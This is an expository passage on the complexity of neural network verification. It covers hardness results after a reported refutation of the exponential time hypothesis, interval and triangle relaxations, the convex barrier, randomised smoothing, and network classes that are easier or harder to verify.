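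The exponent in the new running time grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and take logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √log n is ¾ when n = 2⁶⁴ and falls to ½ only when n = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The algorithm's actual behaviour is even less favourable. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's parameter choices to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version that attains the main bound, this happens only when a formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store.

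*Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method of today's SAT solvers in practice. For decades, many theorists believed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which implies that 3-SAT takes exponential time. ETH turned out to be false, but no particular formula has become easier to solve as a result, which shows how little theorems about growth rates tell us about particular instances.

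### What remains of the lower bounds for verification

The refutation removes the justification for the lower bounds derived from ETH, but it doesn't disprove them, because a false assumption can have true consequences.

Wurm's reduction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 4n + 2m + 1 units. A standard technique called sparsification lets us assume that m is at most a constant multiple of n, so the number of units, N, grows linearly with n. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) therefore implies that verifying networks with N units takes at least 2^(cN) steps for some constant c > 0.

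Most of this bound follows from an older hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. SH rules out an exponent of L^0.99 but allows L / log L, and the new algorithms don't save enough steps to contradict it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert old lower bounds into ones based on SH. If a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT produces instances of size at most about (n + m)^b, then SH implies that no algorithm solves the target problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps on instances of size N. The paper applies this to many problems, mostly about graphs.

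The theorem also applies directly to neural network verification, which isn't on their list. Wurm's network has at most 4(n + m) + 1 units, so b is 1. Under SH, therefore, no algorithm verifies every network with N units in 2^(N^0.99) steps, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. For verifying large networks, the difference between this bound and 2^(cN) hardly matters.

The refutation also doesn't provide a faster verifier. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that the new algorithm applies to satisfiability with fixed clause length and not to NP problems in general, because translating other problems into 3-SAT often adds too many variables. The saving is so small that a modest increase in variables cancels it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives graph theory examples in which a natural encoding needs about n log n variables, which is enough to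 remove the advantage.

One of the problems that Fortnow and Gasarch mention, Subset Sum, bears directly on verification. It asks whether some of n given positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to a target t. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. To encode the problem as a network, give each number aᵢ an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. Let K be the largest of the numbers, and let uᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's output is

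−|a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − t| − K(u₁ + … + uₙ).

Two ReLU units compute the absolute value, since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). Two more compute each distance, since uᵢ = ½ − |xᵢ − ½|. The network therefore has one hidden layer with 2n + 2 units.

Rounding every input to the nearest whole number changes the sum by at most K(u₁ + … + uₙ), so it never lowers the output. At whole-number inputs, the distances are all 0 and the output is minus the gap between the chosen sum and the target t. So the output reaches 0 if some subset adds up to t, and otherwise is at most −1 everywhere. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 9, the input (1, 0, 1) gives 0. With the target 10, no subset adds up to 10, so the property "the output is at most −1" is true.

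A verifier whose running time had an exponent that grew more slowly than N, the number of units, would therefore solve Subset Sum much faster than any known algorithm. Exact verification may well take exponential time in the number of units even if 3-SAT does not. However, Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers are long, with roughly as many binary digits as there are numbers. When there are many numbers, the construction therefore needs weights with much more precision than those of trained networks.

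Other lower bounds concern networks with few inputs. Assuming ETH, Froese and colleagues showed that a verifier essentially cannot avoid checking every linear piece, even when d, the number of inputs, is small. For a fixed number of layers, the running time must contain n to a power proportional to d. They also proved a weaker result that replaces ETH with FPT ≠ W[1], the standard assumption in the study of problems with a small parameter. Roughly, the assumption is that no algorithm finds k mutually connected points in a graph of n points in time F(k)·n^c, where c is a constant that does not grow with k. It implies that no verifier runs in time F(d) times a fixed polynomial in the network's size. Such a verifier would be very useful for networks with five or ten inputs, but it cannot exist if FPT ≠ W[1], even if ETH is false.

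Under FPT ≠ W[1], the power of n could still grow more slowly than d, for example as √d. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports a new hypothesis, proposed by Szeider, that would rule this out. It assumes that it is hard to find one point from each row of a k × k grid such that all the chosen points are mutually connected. This implies that finding k mutually connected points in a general graph takes time n to a power proportional to k. The reduction of Froese and colleagues keeps the number of inputs proportional to k, so the hypothesis would restore their original bound.

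A result of Weng and colleagues needs an even weaker assumption. They used ETH to show that just approximating the smallest label-changing perturbation to within a factor of about ln n, for a network with n hidden units, takes more than 2^o(n^c) steps for some constant c > 0. Since c can be arbitrarily small, the result also follows from SH, or from a more cautious replacement that Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) suggest in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*. Their replacement assumes that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

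### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, but the events of October made some of the usual reasons look weaker. In a note written two years earlier and published after the refutation, Gasarch listed his reasons for believing various hardness assumptions. His main evidence for ETH and two similar conjectures about simpler problems was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. AI systems then found faster algorithms for all three within a month. For P ≠ NP, he had an additional reason that he considered more compelling: a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. ETH and the other two conjectures had no comparable support, so their refutation is only mild evidence against P ≠ NP.

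In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes that the refutation of ETH lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. His confidence rose to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026.

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. It concerns circuits that start from variables and constants and only add and multiply. The determinant of an n × n matrix has such a circuit of polynomial size. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The new proofs show that it has no circuit of polynomial size. Anthropic's lower bound is exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The proofs cover all number systems except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and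 minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

This doesn't settle P versus NP because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also compare numbers, branch on the result and read individual binary digits, and a lower bound for algebraic circuits leaves open whether these operations would help. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques. For Boolean circuits, which work on single bits, nobody has yet found a problem in NP that provably needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input length. One natural route to proving P ≠ NP would require a much stronger bound, one that grows faster than every polynomial.

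Opinions differ on how soon a proof will come. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as saying on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Three weeks earlier, before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. He still believed that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

A proof of P ≠ NP would make step (3) unconditional: every polynomial-time verifier would fail on infinitely many instances. The proof would not affect step (4), because the gaps between certifying and deciding, and between one network and all networks, do not depend on how certain P ≠ NP is. Most of the stronger claims in the table would still need their own assumptions. However, if the proof showed that some problem in NP has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, NP ⊄ BPP would follow, because polynomial-size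 circuits can replace any polynomial-time randomised algorithm.

A proof of P = NP would refute step (2) and show that a sound and complete polynomial-time verifier exists. It might not produce a usable one, because the polynomial could have a very high degree or enormous constants. Basu and Sabin make the same point about code-breaking, where the shortcut might be too slow in practice even if P = NP. The algorithm that refuted ETH is a precedent, since it is no better than exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer.

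## Fast certificates that sometimes answer "unknown"

A sound verifier that may answer "unknown" can run in polynomial time. Most such verifiers use a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every combination of values the network can compute on the region X. If no point of this larger set violates the property, no input in X does. If some point does violate it, the network may never produce that point, so the verifier answers "unknown".

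*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states this as a theorem for ReLU networks, convex input regions and linear properties, with running time polynomial in the layer widths. Soundness takes one line to prove, because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The paper also asserts, without naming an assumption, that complete verifiers need exponential time in the worst case, which nobody has proved.

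### Interval bound propagation

The simplest relaxation replaces every number in the network with an interval that is sure to contain it. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, list the rules:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

−[a, b] = [−b, −a]

λ[a, b] = [λa, λb] for λ ≥ 0

ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

The last rule works because ReLU never decreases. A program starts with the interval for each input and applies the rules layer by layer. If the intervals entering a layer contain the true values, the intervals leaving it do too, so the final interval is sound. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

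Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

for x between −1 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0 and then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. In the first unit, x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. In the second, x lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU turns this into [0, 1]. Subtracting gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2].

An output of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it doesn't track that both units depend on the same x. In a simpler example from Baader and colleagues, interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1] for x − x when x is in [0, 1].

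### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation keeps the connection between a unit's weighted sum, s, and its output, y. Suppose s is known to lie between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always active and y = s. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. Both equations are exact. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation, and the relaxation uses three inequalities:

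y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against s, these conditions enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the graph of ReLU between s = l and s = u, and the third joins the ends. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains this graph. Since all the conditions are linear, a linear program can find the largest and smallest outputs they allow.

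For the function f, the first unit is always active, so its output is x + 1. The second is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The network's output is x + 1 − y. Because y ≥ x, the output is at most 1. Because y ≤ (x + 1)/2, the output is at least (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. The relaxation therefore gives [0, 1], the exact range. It allows some impossible combinations, such as x = 0 with y = ½, but none of them takes the output outside that range.

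In a deeper network, the program must first find l and u for every unit. It can do this one layer at a time by solving two linear programs per unit, or about 2N linear programs of polynomial size for N units. Rounding each bound outwards keeps the numbers short and preserves soundness. The total time is polynomial but can be long, since practical networks can have millions of units, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

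Faster methods avoid linear programming by keeping just one line above each unstable unit's graph and one below. They substitute these lines backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. For f, a lower line y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1 gives an upper bound of 2 − α on the output. The method of Weng and colleagues makes the two lines parallel, so α is ½ and the bound is 1½. With α = 1, the bound is exactly 1.

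### A true property that the relaxation misses

The eight-clause network from the hardness proof has three inputs between 0 and 1. It encodes a contradictory formula, and its output never exceeds 7. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 24. It computes each clause's value as a number in [0, 3] minus a number in [0, 2], so its upper bound for each of the eight clauses is 3.

The triangle relaxation does much better but still fails. For an input z, the value of the variable is 2 ReLU(z − ½), since the other term in its formula is 0 when z is at most 1. The weighted sum z − ½ ranges from −½ to ½, so the upper side of the triangle allows this value to be as large as z. Likewise, the value of the negation can be as large as 1 − z. When every input is ½, all six literals can therefore equal ½. Each clause's three literals then add up to 1½, which the next layer cuts to 1. All eight clauses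 count as satisfied, so the relaxation reaches 8.

At the input (½, ½, ½), the real network outputs 0. Wurm designed the network so that a variable and its negation could never both be partly true, but the relaxation allows them to be. The property "the output is at most 7" is true, but the verifier can only answer "unknown".

For any formula with m clauses of three literals, satisfiable or not, the triangle relaxation reaches m at the centre of the cube, so it never proves unsatisfiability on this family of networks.

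Splitting the region solves the problem for the eight-clause network. Dividing each input's range at ½ cuts the cube into eight smaller cubes. In the small cube where all inputs are at least ½, every first-layer unit is stable and all three negations are exactly 0. The clause (not a or not b or not c) contributes nothing there, so the relaxation gives at most 7. A different clause drops out in each of the other small cubes, and the eight relaxations together prove the property. With n variables, the same method needs 2ⁿ small cubes, while branch and bound is designed to use far fewer.

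### The convex barrier and what came after it

By 2019, researchers had developed many relaxations that were faster or tighter than earlier ones, but Salman and colleagues showed that a large class of them shared a limit. Any method that relaxes each layer separately, using upper and lower bounds on each weighted sum, can do no better than the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation. For ReLU networks, the best one is the triangle relaxation with the tightest bounds it can compute for itself. The limit also applies to several methods that use the dual of the optimisation problem and had looked like a separate approach.

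They then measured how good this best case was, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One network had two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using images altered by an attack program. Its robust error is the share of test images that it misclassifies after some change of at most ε to each pixel. With ε = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an exact solver with a one-hour time limit placed the robust error between 16% and 34%. The full triangle relaxation could show only that it was at most 62%, and a much faster method gave an upper bound of 71%.

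The gap was smaller when the network had been trained for this kind of certificate. With the same network size and ε, the exact robust error was 14.5% and the triangle relaxation gave 17.2%. Salman and colleagues accepted that their barrier need not matter if training can produce networks on which relaxations are accurate.

The barrier applies only to the type of method for which it was defined. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past it with a tighter relaxation of single neurons, and its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier. Bollig's small network, whose output is the larger of two inputs, shows how a tighter relaxation can help. On the unit square, its output simplifies to x₂ + y, where y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation allows y to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so at the input (1, 1) the output can reach 1½. But y never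 exceeds 1 − x₂ on the square. The triangle relaxation misses this constraint because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, not x₂ itself. Adding the constraint gives the correct maximum of 1.

The example comes from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* by Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024). They studied the strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time. For each layer, it computes the smallest convex set (the convex hull) containing all the combinations of inputs and outputs that are possible given the set it computed for the previous layer. They proved that even this relaxation is incomplete and that its error can be arbitrarily large.

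The eight-clause network shows why. Every literal is 0 or 1 at each corner of the cube, and ½ at the average of the eight corners. A convex set that contains the corners must also contain their average. The network never produces this point, but the analysis of the next layer cannot rule it out, so it again counts all eight clauses as satisfied.

| Network | True maximum | Intervals | Triangle | Strongest layer-by-layer relaxation |
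|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bollig's network on the unit square | 1 | 2 | 1½ | 1 |
| Eight-clause network on the unit cube | 7 | 24 | 8 | 8 |

A relaxation can also treat several consecutive layers together. Mao and colleagues proved that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, is still inexact for some networks. Adding layers that only copy their inputs can always separate the two parts of the network that the relaxation needs to consider together. A relaxation that covers the full depth is exact, but as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes, producing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than verifying it.

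These theorems hold whether or not P = NP. They prove that particular kinds of relaxation fail, however long the computation takes, whereas the argument from P ≠ NP applies to every sound polynomial-time method.

### Where the exponential cost goes

Mao and colleagues also have a positive theorem that may seem to conflict with the hardness of verification. They state that for any ReLU network and any convex polytope of inputs, another network computes the same function on that polytope, and the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds for this second network. They build it by keeping the original network and adding units that copy the inputs into every hidden layer, which takes only d extra units per layer for d inputs.

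If both the rewriting and the relaxation took polynomial time, they would form a sound and complete polynomial-time verifier. So if P ≠ NP, at least one of them must sometimes take longer. The rewriting here is fast, so the relaxation must be the slow step, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that computing it is "potentially intractable". Their proof assumes that, once the inputs are available at the last layer, the relaxation computes the convex hull of the network's true outputs. For a network with one output, that hull is the interval from the true minimum to the true maximum, and computing that interval is the verification problem.

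The copies don't help a relaxation that builds each layer's hull only from the previous one. In the eight-clause network, the average of the corners now has three extra coordinates, all equal to ½, but the later layers don't use them and the bound is still 8. The construction therefore needs a stronger relaxation than the paper's layer-by-layer one.

A different rewriting does give exact bounds, even with intervals. If M is the output of the eight-clause network, replace it with

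7 − ReLU(7 − M).

This equals M whenever M is at most 7, so the function on the cube is unchanged. Intervals put M between 0 and 24, so 7 − M lies between −17 and 7, and its ReLU between 0 and 7. The new output therefore lies between 0 and 7, which is the exact range. The certificate takes almost no time to compute, but whoever wrote the new network had to know that the maximum was 7. Capping the output below its true maximum would have changed the function. Checking that a cap leaves the function unchanged is again the verification problem, so the difficulty has moved from the relaxation to the rewriting.

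### Networks with tight interval bounds

Whether a fast method succeeds depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The function f from the first example can also be written as

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 1)).

For x between −1 and 1, interval propagation now gives [0, 1] instead of [−1, 2]. Baader and colleagues proved that nearly exact bounds are possible for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region. For any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the region, interval propagation gives a lower bound within δ of the minimum of f on that box and an upper bound within δ of the maximum.

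The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices of height δ/2. A separate small network approximates each slice, and its output is clipped so that interval bounds can never overestimate it by more than the slice's height. For any box, most slices are completely full, completely empty, or fully spanned by f's values on the box. Only a few slices near f's minimum and maximum on the box add any error.

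So if an accurate and robust classifier exists, so does an accurate classifier whose robustness the simplest relaxation can prove. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training fails to find one, either the network was too small or the training method was not good enough. But they prove only that such networks exist, not how large they must be or how hard they are to find by training.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to other common activation functions. Both proofs construct networks that place a grid over the inputs and use small groups of units to recognise boxes on the grid. Recognising one box with m inputs takes 4m + 2 ReLU units in Wang and colleagues' version, compared with 10m − 3 in the earlier proof. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a colour image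 with 3,072 values, even a grid that divides each value's range in two has 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits.

A cleverer construction cannot avoid the difficulty in general. Wang and colleagues study the problem of estimating a network's smallest and largest outputs to within an error of δ, when its inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. This is NP-hard and coNP-hard for any δ below ½. For larger δ, including ½ itself, it is trivial, because ½ is always an acceptable answer for both.

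Wurm's network gives a short proof for the ReLU case. Let M count the satisfied clauses of a formula with m clauses, and consider the network with output

ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

The output reaches 1 if the formula is satisfiable and is always 0 otherwise, so estimating the maximum with an error below ½ is enough to tell the two cases apart. If a polynomial-time program could turn any network into one with tight interval bounds, interval propagation on the new network would estimate the maximum, and the two steps together would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

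If P ≠ NP, this rules out an efficient converter that works for every network. Developers who choose their own network have an easier task, since they can look for one with tight bounds from the start and discard networks with loose bounds.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's units at all. It needs only the ability to run a classifier f many times. The method defines a new classifier, g, by adding random noise to the input:

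g(x) = the label that f(x + η) is most likely to return,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If f returns the top label with probability at least p, where p is greater than ½, then g returns the same label for every input within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

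Moving the input by a distance r shifts the centre of the noise by r. The proof uses the worst possible f: among all classifiers that return the top label with probability p at x, that probability drops most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r is less than R.

The program usually can't compute p exactly, so it estimates p from random samples. Suppose f gives the same label to 9,100 out of 10,000 noisy copies of an image. A standard confidence bound then shows that p is at least 0.9, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. That chance applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certified images, about ten on average could have certificates that rely on an overestimate of p. Taking more samples makes errors rarer, but no finite number of samples can eliminate them.

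The Euclidean radius also covers smaller changes to individual pixels than its size suggests. In an image with 3,072 values, changing every value by ε moves the image a distance of ε√3072, or about 55ε. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of just under 3/255 per value. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74.

The guarantee applies to g, not f. The classifier from the hardness proof for local robustness shows how different the two can be. If the formula has 20 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, and the cube is scaled so that its corners are 0.1 from its centre, then f returns the second label at the centre and the first label at the corner that satisfies the formula. So f has a counterexample at a distance of 0.1.

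Random noise around the centre rarely changes the label, because it must push all 20 inputs in the right directions. This happens with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, so f will probably return the second label for all 100,000 samples. With σ = 0.5 and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the program then certifies a radius of about 1.9. The certificate is correct because g does return the second label everywhere within that radius.

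A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy g, running f on many noisy copies of each input and taking the most common label. This multiplies the computation needed for each prediction, and f must be accurate on noisy inputs for g to be useful. But the number of samples needed to estimate p to a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method can certify classifiers much too large for exact verification.

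## Networks and properties that are easier or harder to verify

The hardness theorem is about the class of instances that pair any ReLU network with regions X and Y described by linear inequalities. A smaller class may leave out the hard instances, and a larger one may contain even harder ones.

### Few inputs and few layers

In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, each unit switches between active and inactive where its weighted sum is zero. These points form a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs). The n hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear inside each one.

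Let R(n, d) be the largest possible number of regions. The other n − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one, which has dimension d − 1, into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each of these pieces splits one existing region in two, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and this leads to

R(n, d) = 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a fixed d, the sum grows like nᵈ/d!, which is a polynomial in n. A verifier can go through the regions and solve one linear program in each for every inequality of Y. The table gives the work for 100 units and one inequality, at 1,000 linear programs a second.

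| Inputs | Regions, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ | about 600 years |

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) based a verification algorithm on this count in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. They were interested in networks that control machines, and these networks often have few inputs.

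They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm, again for a fixed number of inputs, for two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes N linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. Each pair of linear functions is equal along at most one hyperplane, so there are at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes. These divide the input space into regions, and within each region the order of the functions is fixed, so the network is linear. With 20 linear functions and two inputs, there are at most 190 hyperplanes and 18,146 regions.

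Any continuous piecewise linear function can be written in this form, which might suggest that every ReLU network with few inputs is easy to verify. But as Ferlez and Shoukry point out, the lattice network may have to be exponentially larger than the original. A simple example is the function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number. After 50 layers, the network has only 100 units but 2⁵⁰ linear pieces, or about 10¹⁵, all different. A lattice network would need a separate linear function for each. With one hidden layer, 100 units and one input produce at most 101 pieces.

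Depth therefore has to be fixed as well. Froese and colleagues enumerate the regions of a deeper network one layer at a time. Within each region, the earlier layers are linear, so the weighted sums in the next layer are linear too, and its units cut the region into at most R(n, d) parts. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. R(50, 5) is 2,369,936, so the bound for all six layers is its sixth power, about 2 × 10³⁸. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, but still too many to enumerate. The actual number of regions may be much smaller.

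### Few unstable neurons

Limiting the number of unstable neurons also makes verification tractable, for any number of inputs and layers. Only these neurons have two cases to consider, so with k of them, a verifier needs to check at most 2ᵏ patterns, each with linear programs of polynomial size. For k = 20, that is about a million patterns, whether the network has 100 neurons or 100,000.

Deciding exactly which units are unstable can be as hard as verification itself, but the algorithm doesn't need the exact set. It can run interval propagation first and split every unit not proven stable. Splitting a stable unit adds work but causes no error.

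The networks in Wurm's hardness proof have many unstable neurons. On the unit cube, a formula with n variables and m clauses usually produces 2n + m of them, which is 14 of the 29 neurons in the eight-clause network. For a given network, the number also depends on the region X, and shrinking X can reduce it but never increase it. Developers can also train networks to have few unstable neurons.

### One hidden layer with many inputs

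If the number of inputs is unrestricted, verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The Subset Sum network described earlier has this shape, but it needs very precise weights. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses cuts in graphs to give a proof that doesn't need such precise weights.

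Take a graph in which each edge between points i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which may be negative. A cut divides the points into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether some cut has positive weight is NP-complete. The corresponding network has one input per point and computes the sum, over all edges, of

wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

using two ReLU units for each absolute value. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the weight of the cut.

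The outputs at other inputs are combinations of cut weights. Suppose the pairs among three points a, b and c have weights 2 for ab, −1 for bc and −3 for ac. Separating b from the others gives a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1, and separating a gives 2 − 3 = −1. At the input a = 0, c = 0.4, b = 1, the output is 2 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.2, which is 0.4 times the weight of the cut that separates a, plus 0.6 times the weight of the cut that separates b. The same decomposition works for any input once its values are sorted, and the multipliers are never negative, so the output can be positive only if some cut has positive weight.

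Halving every input halves the output, so if any input gives a positive output, some input as close to zero as we like does too. Changing the biases can move this behavior from zero to any other point in the input space. Verification therefore stays hard on every region that contains even a tiny ball, so the difficulty doesn't come from the shape of X. Weights of up to about n² are enough for a graph with n points. For 1,000 points, that is about 20 bits, which fits in a 32-bit number.

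For the same kind of network, the difficulty of verification also depends heavily on the property. If all the edge weights are positive, the network is input-convex because it has no negative weights beyond the first layer. To verify "the output is at least t" for such a network, one can replace each equation y = ReLU(s) with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s and minimise the output. Raising y above ReLU(s) never lowers the output, so this linear program gives the exact minimum. Verifying "the output is at most t" on the unit cube requires finding the heaviest cut in the graph, which is NP-hard.

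Similarly, Froese and colleagues prove that for input-convex networks, one can compute in polynomial time how fast the output can change when a single input value moves. When all d values may move at once, as in local robustness, their algorithm solves 2ᵈ linear programs.

For some properties, the complexity of verification depends on whether the network has one hidden layer or two. With one hidden layer, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a network outputs zero on every possible input, because the kinks along each hyperplane must cancel and the program can check the hyperplanes one by one. With two hidden layers, the same problem is coNP-hard, because passing the output of the cut network through one more ReLU unit gives a network that is zero everywhere exactly when no cut has positive weight.

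### How much a small number of inputs helps

Enumeration takes time that grows like nᵈ for a network with n units and d inputs. An algorithm that took F(d)·n^c steps, with the same c for every d, would be much faster. For example, with 1,000 units and five inputs, nᵈ is 10¹⁵, while 2ᵈ·n³ is about 3 × 10¹⁰.

No such verifier exists if FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption introduced earlier. Froese and colleagues prove this even for networks with one hidden layer. They show that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, and in this sense at least as hard as finding k mutually connected points in a graph. Their proof starts from a version of the graph problem in which each point has one of k colours and the solution must contain one point of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the input's value selects a point by its numerical label.

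The labels come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum 9 can come only from 1 and 8. For each input, the network adds 1 if the value is the label of a point of the right colour, and less if it is slightly off. For each pair of inputs, it adds 1 if their sum equals the sum of the labels of two connected points. The network must check sums because a unit in the first hidden layer receives only a single weighted sum and cannot test two inputs separately.

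With three colours, the output reaches 3 + 3 = 6 if three mutually connected points exist, and otherwise it is at most 5. The network has one input per colour, so a verifier that took F(d)·n^c steps would solve the graph problem equally fast. If ETH holds, the same construction gives the lower bound described earlier, n^Ω(d), meaning n to a power at least proportional to d. Enumeration would then be close to optimal.

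Injectivity is easier to verify when a layer's input dimension is small. A layer is injective if no two inputs give the same output, which matters for running a network backwards. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, but Froese, Grillo and Skutella found an algorithm whose search tree has at most about (d + 1)ᵈ nodes, where d is the input dimension. For d = 5, that is about 7,776 nodes, however many units the layer has.

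### One input and four units per layer

With unlimited depth, verification is hard even for a network with a single input. Froese and colleagues proved this for networks with wide layers, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that with only four units per layer, deciding whether some input between 0 and 1 makes the output zero is NP-complete. With one unit per layer, the problem takes polynomial time because the network can only compute a monotone function with few pieces. The cases of two and three units per layer are open.

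The proof encodes an assignment of truth values in the base-4 digits of x, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is ¼ + 3/16 = 7/16. If the first digit is 1, x lies between ¼ and ½, and if it is 3, x lies between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so it needs the gap between these intervals to change its output from one digit's value to the other's. After reading a digit, the network multiplies x by 4 and subtracts the digit, which moves the next digit into first place. It goes through all the digits once for each clause, so its depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

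Most real numbers between 0 and 1 also contain the digits 0 and 2, which encode nothing, so the network must reject these numbers. The proof uses a function that removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise returns 1, which stays 1 in every later round. After n rounds, only valid encodings reach 0. This function has jumps, so the network replaces them with very steep slopes and corrects the few false zeros that result.

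The slopes have to be extremely steep because each later layer can magnify an error. For a formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses, the paper's construction makes each slope 4⁻⁹⁷²² wide, a number that takes almost 20,000 binary digits to write down. That length is polynomial in the size of the formula, as the theorem requires, but developers usually store weights in only 16 or 32 binary digits. The result shows that restricting networks to narrow ones does not remove the worst-case hardness of verification, but it gives little reason to expect that real narrow networks are hard to verify.

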